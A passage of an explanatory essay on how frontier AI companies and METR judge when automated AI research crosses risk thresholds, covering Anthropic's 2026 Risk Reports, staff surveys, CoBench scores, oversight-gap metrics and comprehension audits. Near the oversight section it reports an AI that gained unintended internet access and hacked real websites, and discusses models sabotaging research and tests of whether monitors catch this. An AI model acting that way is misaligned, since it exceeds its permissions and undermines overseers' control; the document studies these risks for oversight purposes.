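The best of these divisions raises Alder's research input by more than three quarters without a new model or more chips. Moving chips to agents helps most here because Alder began with so few chips running them. If it had started with 60,000 chips running agents, moving chips to experiments would have been better.

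Moving chips from serving customers to research loses a company revenue and angers customers, which limits how far it will go. The company may also lack the operational control to move some of its chips, such as those used when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that these services took up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. But a company that believed it was close to a breakthrough, or about to fall behind, could expand its research capacity within days by moving the chips it does control, while hiring people or building data centres would take months.

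### Staff, talent and wages

Total staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A threshold's baseline already includes hiring at that rate.

The benefit of extra staff depends on labour's weight, a, which can be roughly estimated from a company's spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly, each input's share of spending equals its weight, the percentage by which research input rises when that input grows by 1%. Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. When they count only research staff, but include their equity and a broader range of research spending, compute's share is about 75%. They settle on two thirds, which leaves one third for labour.

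With a = 1/3 rather than the half assumed so far, and r = 0, a tenfold increase in labour multiplies research input by 2.2 instead of 3.2, and doubling the staff raises it by about a quarter. At r = −1, tenfold labour multiplies research input by 1.4, and no amount of labour can multiply it by more than 1.5. Ho and Whitfill find that even the mild bottleneck at r = 0 cuts their estimates of the returns to AI research by a factor of three, to below the level at which progress would be self-reinforcing. A company that spends most of its research money on chips should therefore expect less from automating its staff than it would from looking at staff productivity alone.

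Headcount and wages don't capture large differences between people. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, a company could speed up noticeably by hiring away one strong team, without changing its model and with hardly any change in headcount.

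AI could also let a company get more out of the talent it has. Suppose a hundred researchers share their chips equally, and ninety of them get one unit of research from each chip while the best ten get three. The company averages 1.2 units per chip. If the best ten directed all the experiments, it would get 3 units, or 2.5 times as much. Ten people could not write and supervise a hundred people's experiments by hand, but they might with coding agents. The gain would shrink if they ran out of good ideas or of time to read the results. It would also be hard to classify, since AI would make it possible but people would supply the judgement.

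A company with enough AI labour might lose most of its researchers and still progress almost as fast. Whitfill and Wu count an AI system that can fully replace a researcher as additional labour. Suppose a company has a thousand researchers and agents that do the work of nine thousand more. If nine hundred of the researchers left, total labour would fall by 9%. Research input would fall by about 5% at r = 0, with labour's weight back at a half, and by less than 1% at r = −1. However, each of the hundred researchers who stayed would have ten times as much AI work to oversee.

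The calculation changes if the agents can't do every part of the job. TasteVal gives its models a problem to work on, so it doesn't test whether they can pick one worth solving. If people still have to do that, research can go only as fast as the hundred who remain can find good problems for the agents.

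## How Anthropic judged its threshold in 2026

A company has to judge from test scores, trend lines and its staff's impressions whether it has crossed a threshold for automated research. Anthropic made this judgment three times in 2026, concluding in February and August that it had not crossed the threshold and in November that it had.

Anthropic explained the first two decisions in its Risk Reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. A Risk Report covers all the models the company runs, including those only its staff can use, and assesses the company's safeguards as well as the models' abilities. Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, each accompany the release of one model.

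### February: sixteen colleagues

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was not close to doing all the work of research and development by itself, and Anthropic considered this enough to call the risk low for the time being. Anthropic checked only AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for other fields.

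The tests behind this argument had nearly stopped being useful. Opus 4.6 solved an average of about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software engineering problems. But on an internal suite in which models improve machine-learning code and train small models, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. On a second suite, based partly on scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own projects, it scored 0.613. The suite's designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The suite could therefore no longer rule this out for Opus 4.6, though the score didn't establish that the model was equivalent.

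Anthropic also tracked how quickly its models were improving by estimating how much more computing power each model would have needed to match its successor. Progress seemed to have been fairly steady for about a year, but Anthropic had low confidence in this estimate.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a staff survey. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, with better scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. It chose both researchers and people who maintain infrastructure. According to Anthropic, none of them thought the model met this standard. They said it couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and had too little knowledge of the organisation to set priorities. They also said it had plenty of "raw power" but lacked taste and was poor at revising its plans in response to new information.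 Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of output.

The survey question about replacing a junior researcher came from AI R&D-4, the threshold that Anthropic dropped that same month. The new threshold was about compressing two years of AI progress into one. A model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff, so the survey helped to rule out full automation, but it was much weaker evidence about the pace of progress. The productivity estimates were more relevant to pace, and they also suggested that the threshold had not been reached, since doubling every researcher's output would leave overall progress well short of double. But Anthropic based its conclusion on the question about replacing a junior researcher.

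### METR's objections

METR examined this argument between early March and late April, with access to some private material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the original report.

The survey's most serious flaw was its answer options. The lowest probability that staff could choose for the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 45%. Sixteen such answers are therefore compatible with a nearly even chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, which makes them a poor basis for calling a risk very low.

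The answers were also less unanimous than they seemed. Five of the sixteen people initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so changes of mind could only lower the result. If it had also questioned the other eleven, some might have raised their estimates.

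One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the answer as a no. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. In the updated version, METR anticipated that Anthropic would correct the report and gave the accurate result: fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one hadn't said.

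METR also thought the survey's framing might have pushed people towards low answers. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level it was trying to rule in or out, and had put the key question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. The question referred to "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic left out that word when it reported the results. This made the finding sound slightly stronger than it was, because a model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones.

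METR considered the sample size a minor problem. Even if the sixteen had been a random sample and had all said no, about one in six of the technical staff could still have disagreed. A larger survey would have narrowed this range, but it would not have fixed the answer options or people's poor judgment of AI's effect on their own work, which METR's earlier experiment with programmers had shown.

Another objection, which applied to the whole argument, was that AI could speed up progress dramatically without the full automation Anthropic had ruled out. METR gave the example of a company where AI writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses all the results while people choose the overall direction. METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as an early proxy. It thought the assumption was probably right, but nobody had compared the early signs of automation in other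 fields.

METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion, mainly because of outside evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it took months of public use to collect, so a company can't rely on such evidence when deciding whether to start using a new model. It also came too late to show much about Anthropic's current position, because the company had introduced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and METR's review didn't cover it. Anthropic included an update to the February analysis in that model's system card.

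METR recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more people, and let respondents give any percentage or at least choose an option such as "less than 1%". It also suggested that Anthropic report measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

### August: Model 2 and CoBench

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then it had an unreleased model, Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes as apparently more powerful than the best Mythos model on sale. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use, so anyone who judged the company by its released products would have missed the model most relevant to its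 own research.

Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reviews Anthropic's 186-page report in detail. Anthropic again concluded that its models could not replace its entire research staff, especially the senior researchers. Part of the evidence was CoBench, a new test in which the model has to find the root causes of real problems from inside the company that staff had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably, which left harder ones that could distinguish between stronger models.

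| Model | Share of CoBench problems diagnosed |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's mark for a model that could replace its research staff | 85% |

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score 85% on this test. That estimate is not the threshold itself, and Model 2's score of 62.8% does not mean that AI has taken over that share of the company's research.

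The scores understate how many of the original problems the models could diagnose. Suppose Anthropic started with 100 problems and removed 40 because Mythos Preview reliably solved them. Model 2 would diagnose about 38 of the remaining 60. If it could also diagnose the 40 removed problems, its total would be about 78 of the original 100. Under the same assumption, a model at the 85% mark would diagnose 91.

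CoBench improves on the February tests because it uses the company's real problems and no model is close to the maximum score. But it covers only one part of research, so, like OpenAI's tests, it is better at ruling out replacement than at confirming it. A model could score 85% and still be unable to choose a research direction or notice that a project isn't worth finishing. In February, Opus 4.6 had passed the 0.6 mark on the older suite, yet Anthropic concluded that it still couldn't do a junior researcher's job.

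Small differences between scores may not mean much either. Mythos Preview scored 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5, even though the two seem broadly similar in overall ability and Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview was best at. Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview is less than twice that gap. The lead probably reflects a real improvement, but predicting from these three scores when a model will reach 85% would be unwise.

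Staff opinion had shifted since February. Mowshowitz notes that substantial numbers of engineers had begun to say that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months. He thought the failures they described were no worse than one would expect from a junior employee. This is still opinion, with all the problems METR had pointed out, but a constant bias would not produce the change. Staff are also the only people who see the model fail on tasks that nobody has turned into a test.

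Anthropic also looked at other fields this time, which partly answered METR's complaint about the proxy. In robotics, one interviewee estimated that AI had made research about 10% faster. In biotechnology, physical bottlenecks had so far kept language models from shortening development much. Anthropic found it mostly too early to see effects in energy, semiconductors and weapons. These findings fit the assumption that AI research will speed up first, although a single interview is thin evidence about a whole field.

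### Looking for a doubling in a line

Anthropic used its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure the pace of AI progress, which neither CoBench nor a question about replacing staff measures. Anthropic plots each model's score against its date, fits a straight line through the earlier models, and checks whether the scores of later models rise faster. The line through eight leading models up to Opus 4.6 rose about 13.6 points a year, so double that pace would be about 27 points a year.

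Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of the old rate of progress. Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, was only about one point above the line.

A slope is hard to estimate from one unusual model, because the same jump can look like much more or much less than a doubling of the rate, depending on where the measurement starts. Suppose that Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line and that Mythos Preview followed two months later. The old rate would have added 2.3 points in that time, but the index rose by 8.1, so progress looks about 3.6 times as fast. Over the full year before Mythos Preview, the index rose by 19.4 points instead of the 13.6 expected at the old rate, so progress looks only 1.4 times as fast.

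By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Opus models were on the extended line and its Mythos models were several months ahead of it. Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump to Mythos, and a doubling would count only if it was caused by automation. Anthropic concluded that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace of progress. It rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February, and was less confident in the new rating.

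Mowshowitz thought the rating was reasonable but found it hard to believe that AI had made so little difference to the trend. He considered one possible explanation a stretch: that progress was getting harder and AI was making up for it. If so, the wording of the threshold would matter a great deal. Version 3.4 of the policy, which stopped counting that case, took effect on 8 July, one week before the end of the period covered by the August report.

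The index also seems to miss some of what matters for research. Model 2 led on the index by only 1.5 points, or about a month of progress at the old rate, despite its clear lead on CoBench. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic chose not to train Model 2 in many general skills because it was meant for internal work. An index of general benchmarks will underrate such a model, even if it speeds up research more than any of its predecessors.

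### What the next three months added

More models arrived soon after the August report. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic completed its internal training runs in July for Model 2, August to September for Model 3, and September to October for Model 4. METR included all three when it assessed the company that autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that including the internal models makes the whole trend line steeper, whereas the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace.

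A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration look the same until later models show which it was. Anthropic's reading in August was therefore defensible on the data it had, but the later models make it look less likely. Estimates of the speedup rose during the autumn:

| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, February Risk Report | Fairly steady, with low confidence |
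| Anthropic, August Risk Report | Significantly faster, but less than double |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, system card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 times |
| METR, November assessment | About 1.9 times |

Rodriguez reports that METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so METR's figure didn't prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. But when METR reviewed the August report in November, it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who read her colleagues' assessment, thought the company appeared to have crossed it by the time the assessment was published.

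Outsiders can't check much of this. In May, METR published its objections without redactions, though Anthropic had the right to veto the entire review. In November, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. In the post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it. METR's second review therefore rested on much better evidence than its first, but readers have to trust METR's judgement far more.

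### Whether a threshold should bend

Mowshowitz complains more broadly that AI companies treat their thresholds as flexible. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short of a threshold. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because a company rushing to release a model can always find a reason for an exception.

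He doesn't want the rules to be permanent, because companies that could never loosen a rule would avoid writing strict ones. But he thinks they should need much stronger evidence to loosen one than they do now, especially when they are close to crossing a threshold, and should sometimes accept real drawbacks from a rule that has come to look foolish. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

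Anthropic defends flexibility by saying that its earlier wordings were ambiguous or counted cases it hadn't meant to include. It also regards the threshold as an early warning, so crossing it would not mean that the catastrophe it fears had begun. These are good reasons to correct a badly written rule. But the July correction made the threshold harder to meet shortly before Anthropic judged itself against it, and outsiders can't reliably tell whether such a correction is principled or just convenient. Anthropic would have helped them by publishing its verdict under both wordings.

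In November the same flexibility allowed Anthropic to decide that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in an amended prospectus for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then announced in a second amendment, filed on 10 November, that it had. Anthropic did not base this decision on what it had observed from current models. In a system card dated 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

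The two statements are compatible because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. To avoid the threshold, Anthropic could have pointed to the system card and waited. Instead, it applied the part of the threshold's wording that counts expected progress, and declared the threshold met less than three months after publishing the opposite conclusion. It had planned to finish a set of security and oversight measures by the time its models reached the threshold. In August, Mowshowitz had judged that it was not close to finishing them all.

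## What can be observed before a threshold is crossed

Anthropic based its November decision partly on a forecast. A company can make such a forecast only if something it can measure changes before the danger arises. AI companies can measure many things internally, but the earliest signs tend to be the hardest to interpret.

### Which signs move first

Automation speeds up AI progress in stages. A model becomes able to do a research task, the company starts to rely on it for that task, experiments finish sooner, and months later a better model comes out of training. Whether a sign is leading or lagging depends on which stage the threshold marks. Suppose researchers at Alder, the imaginary company with a hundred thousand chips for experiments, spend most of their day checking the work of AI agents. AI has already taken over much of the research, so this is a lagging indicator for a threshold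 based on automation. But the pace of progress may not double for another year, so the same sign is a leading indicator for Anthropic's doubling test.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for automated research. They regard tests of research ability as leading indicators and warn that many of the others show only automation that has already happened. The table gives a rough idea of when each would move:

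| Group | Before AI takes over the work | As AI takes over the work | Once progress speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores on AI research tasks; AI alone compared with people and with mixed teams | None | Fall in the computing needed to reach a given score |
| Workflow | What AI agents may do without approval | How researchers spend their time; AI's part in major decisions; staff views on productivity | None |
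| Compute and staffing | None | Division of computing power; compute's share of research spending; number and performance of researchers | None |
| Oversight | Whether monitors catch a model told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour | Defects in AI-written work; real attempts at sabotage | None |

A company can run capability tests before it gives a model any real work. Toner and colleagues sort the tests they would like to see into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy for a whole research programme. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. TasteVal, published in October, partly covers the third, since the models it tests design their own experiments but don't choose the problem.

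Scores on the top rung may barely move until shortly before full automation, so Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long models take to get from each rung to the next. If models took two years to get from the first rung to the second but only eight months from the second to the third, a company would have some reason to expect them to reach the fourth soon. This is weak evidence, because setting strategy might be hard for reasons that don't affect the lower rungs.

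Another useful test compares AI alone with teams of people and AI. As long as the teams do better, people are still contributing something, so the warning sign would be their lead shrinking to nothing. This fits Anthropic's replacement test well, since a company still needs its researchers if they improve on what its models produce. The choice of tasks can distort the result, because precise tasks favour AI alone and vague, lengthy ones favour teams. Outsiders can run this comparison on any public model, but recruiting skilled people is expensive.

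### Signs inside the company

A model may be able to do a task that nobody gives it, so measuring how much research AI does requires information from inside the company.

Chan and colleagues suggest tracking researchers' time with software that uses AI to classify their on-screen activity, such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing AI output. A steady shift of hours from doing research to directing agents would be a warning. But hours also shift when a company changes its priorities, and the software can't record the time researchers spend thinking away from their screens. Only the company can collect this information, and its staff may object to the surveillance.

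A list of what AI agents may do without approval could give earlier notice, because a company normally grants a permission before its agents use it. The list might show that agents can change production code on their own but need a person's approval to start a training run. If the company dropped that requirement for large training runs, it would be a clear warning. The list is misleading if managers grant exceptions easily, or if reviewers approve hundreds of requests a day with little scrutiny.

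Chan and colleagues therefore also propose asking staff how AI contributed to each major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing up the company's chips. Staff might play down AI's role to protect their reputations, and the answers would reveal so much about the company's strategy that it would probably share them only in confidence.

Companies already track their chips closely, so they could easily report how they divide their computing power. The warning sign is internal use of AI agents growing faster than customer use. Comparing the two helps separate automation from ordinary business growth. But agents can do more work even as their share of chips falls. If a company cuts that share from 10% to 5%, and the agents need only a third as much computing for the same work, they do 1.5 times as much. Outsiders can estimate a company's total spending on computing, but they rarely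 learn how much goes to research agents.

Outsiders can follow hiring more easily, through sources such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might keep hiring researchers even as it automates their work, because people can become more valuable until AI can do the last few tasks. Toner and colleagues add that if AI took over quickly, a company might sideline its researchers before it changed how it hired or fired. A switch from hiring junior engineers to hiring research scientists would be more informative than the number of researchers, because it would suggest that managers expected AI to take over the engineering.

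Nearly all these metrics can mislead when only the last few tasks remain to be automated. Suppose a research cycle used to take ten days, one of them spent choosing the idea, and AI has cut the other nine days to half a day. The cycle now takes 1.5 days. If AI then learns to choose ideas in a tenth of a day, the cycle falls to 0.6 days, so research becomes 2.5 times as fast. Yet the share of the original work that AI does rises only from 90% to 100%.

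The companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and might understate automation for fear that governments would intervene. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run some of the surveys using a standard method. They also want governments to set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures, such as how companies divide their computing power, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

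### The oversight gap

Several of the metrics help track the oversight gap, which is the oversight that research needs minus the oversight it gets. Suppose Alder's agents make 2,000 changes to its code each week and each change needs 15 minutes of a person's attention, so the research needs 500 hours of oversight a week. If staff spend 400 hours on it, the gap is 100 hours. A year later, the agents make 8,000 changes a week and staff spend 800 hours reviewing them. The research now needs 2,000 hours, so the gap has grown to 1,200 hours even though staff do twice as much reviewing.

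Chan and colleagues distinguish the oversight a company achieves from its capacity for oversight, which includes staff time, expertise and monitoring tools. If Alder had staff who could do another 400 hours of reviewing, the gap would stay the same until they did it. Oversight also requires understanding, which hours don't measure, and people disagree about how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on whether the need for oversight is rising or falling, rather than on its absolute level.

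The most direct measure of the gap is the number of defects in AI-written work. A company would take a random sample of code changes, analyses and training logs, and record how closely people had reviewed each one. It would then count the defects found later and record how long they took to find. If defects become more common while the level of review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than it used to. This measure fails when people struggle to notice AI's mistakes, because the count would then be too low. It is also slow, because defects in a scientific analysis can take a long time to emerge.

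A company can also count how often its models try to undermine its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. A rising count is a warning, but a count of zero may only mean that the monitoring is poor. Mowshowitz points out that in one evaluation, Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three of those cases it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review.

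A company can learn how much its monitors miss by telling a model to misbehave in a copy of its research environment and seeing how often the monitors catch it. A METR employee who probed Anthropic's monitoring for weaknesses found several new ones, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Such tests don't show whether a model would misbehave without being told to.

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI plays a larger part in major decisions and defects in its work are also increasing, the company has more reason to worry than if only one of these were happening.

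### What a late warning costs

Suppose a company's AI improves by one unit a month. Automation doubles the pace to two units a month, and three months later the pace doubles again to four:

| Months since the first doubling | Progress at the old pace | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 |

Random variation in the measurements hides the change for the first three months. By the time the company notices, it has made six units of progress instead of three, and the pace is about to double again. If it then needs three months to confirm the finding and put safeguards in place, it will have made 18 units of progress before it acts, which would have taken a year and a half at the old pace. If it had noticed immediately and needed the same three months, it would have acted after only six units. Noticing three months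 late adds 12 units of progress before the company acts, because its response then takes place after the pace has doubled again.

Three months is not a pessimistic assumption. At that point the company is only three months ahead of its previous trend. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's previous trend, and Anthropic did not think AI had caused that jump. If Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR considers plausible, Anthropic took nearly four months to declare that the threshold had been met.

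A leading indicator would help a great deal. If researchers' working hours had shifted two months before the first doubling, and the company had started preparing then, its safeguards would have been ready after only two units of progress. But the company would have had to spend money and staff time based on a change in timesheets.

### Setting the trigger early

A company can also gain time by setting its threshold well below the level it fears. According to the August Risk Report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, the most acute danger Anthropic's doubling test is meant to warn of is compounding AI research that produces something like a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold effective scaleup within a year.

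The margin may be smaller than it looks from those numbers. If a normal year brings a 9-fold scaleup, as in Anthropic's example, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold scaleup. A 1,000-fold scaleup in a year then requires about 3.1 times the normal pace, and a 10-billion-fold scaleup about 10.5 times. The company in the table would pass 3.1 times its old pace in the fourth month, just after it noticed the first doubling. If a normal year instead brought the 35-fold scaleup that Anthropic once estimated for 2018 to 2024, there would be no margin at the 1,000-fold threshold, because a year at double that pace would bring a scaleup of about 1,200-fold.

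Earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards, which Anthropic suggests in its policy, would add to the margin. A company could set one at 1.5 times the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic didn't settle whether the pace had doubled, but its confidence interval started at 1.5, so the estimate would have nearly settled whether the company had passed this lower threshold.

A threshold based on permissions would be even easier to apply. For example, Alder might have to show that its monitors catch most sabotage in tests before it lets agents start large training runs without approval. Lower thresholds cause more false alarms, which a company can tolerate if the response is a review but not if it has to stop work each time.

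Because automated research begins inside the company, a review triggered by a public release can come too late. Under its own rule, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The rule covers risks from automated research and from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those covered in earlier reports, including, at a minimum, any model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

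The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, not when the model starts work. If the company took two months to reach that determination, the public could wait three months for the analysis. Anthropic can keep using the model while it writes the analysis. The "fully autonomous" standard is also hard to meet. On Epoch AI's scale, none of Anthropic's research in August was fully autonomous. A model could do most of the research, with people approving the results, and still not qualify for automatic coverage. Anthropic would then have to judge whether the model posed significantly greater risks.

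A review before internal deployment avoids some of this delay. Anthropic carried one out for Model 2, its unreleased research model, and at first deployed the model only where controls were better. Mowshowitz was glad to see this but noted that the review was short and consisted mostly of discussions among key people. The review also relied mainly on evidence from earlier versions of the model. This is hard to avoid because the best evidence about how a model behaves in real research comes from using it for real research.

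### Testing whether people still understand the research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a rule for when a company should stop, which even a complete set of metrics doesn't provide. Under this rule, the people responsible for a piece of research must be able to explain it to an independent auditor. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can.

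The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who work inside it long enough to learn its systems. They choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs, but the people who directed the work and accepted its results have to answer for all of it. The auditors study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to prepare.

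The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The team may use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone understands each important aspect and already understood it when the team approved the work. The depth required depends on the subject:

| Depth required | Subjects |
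|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | What happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does |

The last row doesn't require a team to do better than the rest of the field, because nobody in the industry can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does.

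The auditors then give the team a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline, or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause all releases, including internal ones, of systems that depend on the contribution until the team fixes the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The company may not discipline individuals for failing, which should make them less tempted to cheat.

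Auditors can check only a sample of contributions. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the failure rate is 25%, a company that runs 17 audits a quarter has a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, it would need 90 audits for the same chance. Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, because 17 audits would still turn up at least one 58% of the time at the 5% rate. The company would need more audits to distinguish a few careless teams from a general loss of understanding.

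Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in the public code of AI projects from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code. Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use. The share of changes from bulk-submitting accounts that anyone reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, though it fell less among projects that stayed active throughout.

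Reviewers may have run out of time. If contributors submit nearly three times as much code and reviewers leave a bit less than half as many comments per line, the total number of comments rises by only about 30%. This calculation is rough, because it combines figures for different groups, but it fits the idea that reviewers are spreading a nearly fixed amount of attention over more code. The drop in comments per line is weaker evidence that people understand less, because some reviewers may question an AI about the code and then comment less. Open-source projects also differ from frontier companies, where most of the relevant research takes place.

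The audits are still a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues want to start with a pilot that has no binding consequences. Few organisations have the expertise to carry them out, and those that do often depend on AI companies for access, which may make them reluctant to fail a company. A team that understands its work well can still miss a flaw that a model has hidden in it. A company could also pass every audit while its research became ten times as fast, so the audits help with oversight but don't replace a threshold based on pace.

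### Whether the evidence could settle the dispute in time

Better indicators may not persuade people who disagree about where automated research is heading. At the workshop Toner and colleagues describe, those who expected acceleration and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. If models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting a plateau could call this a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting acceleration could blame the software and predict a sudden improvement once it was fixed. If AI took over more and more research tasks, someone expecting a plateau could say that these were the easy ones.

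Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance, or to rule one out. They still thought it was worth collecting better evidence, and marked three indicators as both feasible and especially valuable: the length of task that AI can complete, the pace of AI research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Some evidence on all three has since become available for Anthropic. It shows that progress has sped up, but both sides can accept that and still disagree about what happens next.

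The tasks that a company's staff take on could help distinguish the views more clearly. One theory at the workshop was that people will remain central because research keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If so, staff should take on new tasks as AI takes over the old ones. Anthropic looked for such an increase between January and July 2026 and found none. This counts against the theory, though six months is a short time and an AI agent did the classifying.

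Participants also disagreed about how soon automated AI research would affect the outside world. Some thought that AI good enough to do this research would be good at almost everything. Others expected it to need large amounts of data or slow trial and error in each new field, which would give governments some time to respond after research inside the companies had become highly automated.

A threshold has to work despite these disagreements, and many researchers doubt that a precise one can. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. According to Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But interviewees were sceptical about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or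 governments when AI crosses them. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people worry about.

Anthropic had this problem with its own threshold, which it reworded twice within five months as it tried to specify what it was worried about. This is a serious objection to using any single measurement to halt a company's research. It matters less for a threshold that only triggers a review, because a false alarm then takes up some staff time and the reviewers can decide whether the danger is real.

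## Laws and limits that apply to the company

Legislators can rarely amend a law as quickly as Anthropic reworded its threshold, so they need a trigger that will still cover the right companies or models several years later. Early bills mostly based the trigger on how much computing power was used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating companies rather than individual models, with a trigger such as a developer's total spending.

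### The case for a spending trigger

The sample wording in one proposal covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and legislators could instead count only spending on computing. A company above the threshold would have to manage the risks of all its frontier work, including some that have little to do with any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal an unpublished algorithm, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

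American law already treats banks in much the same way. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so many banking rules depend on the size of the bank. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve one product at a time, which works because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is much more like banking than drug development.

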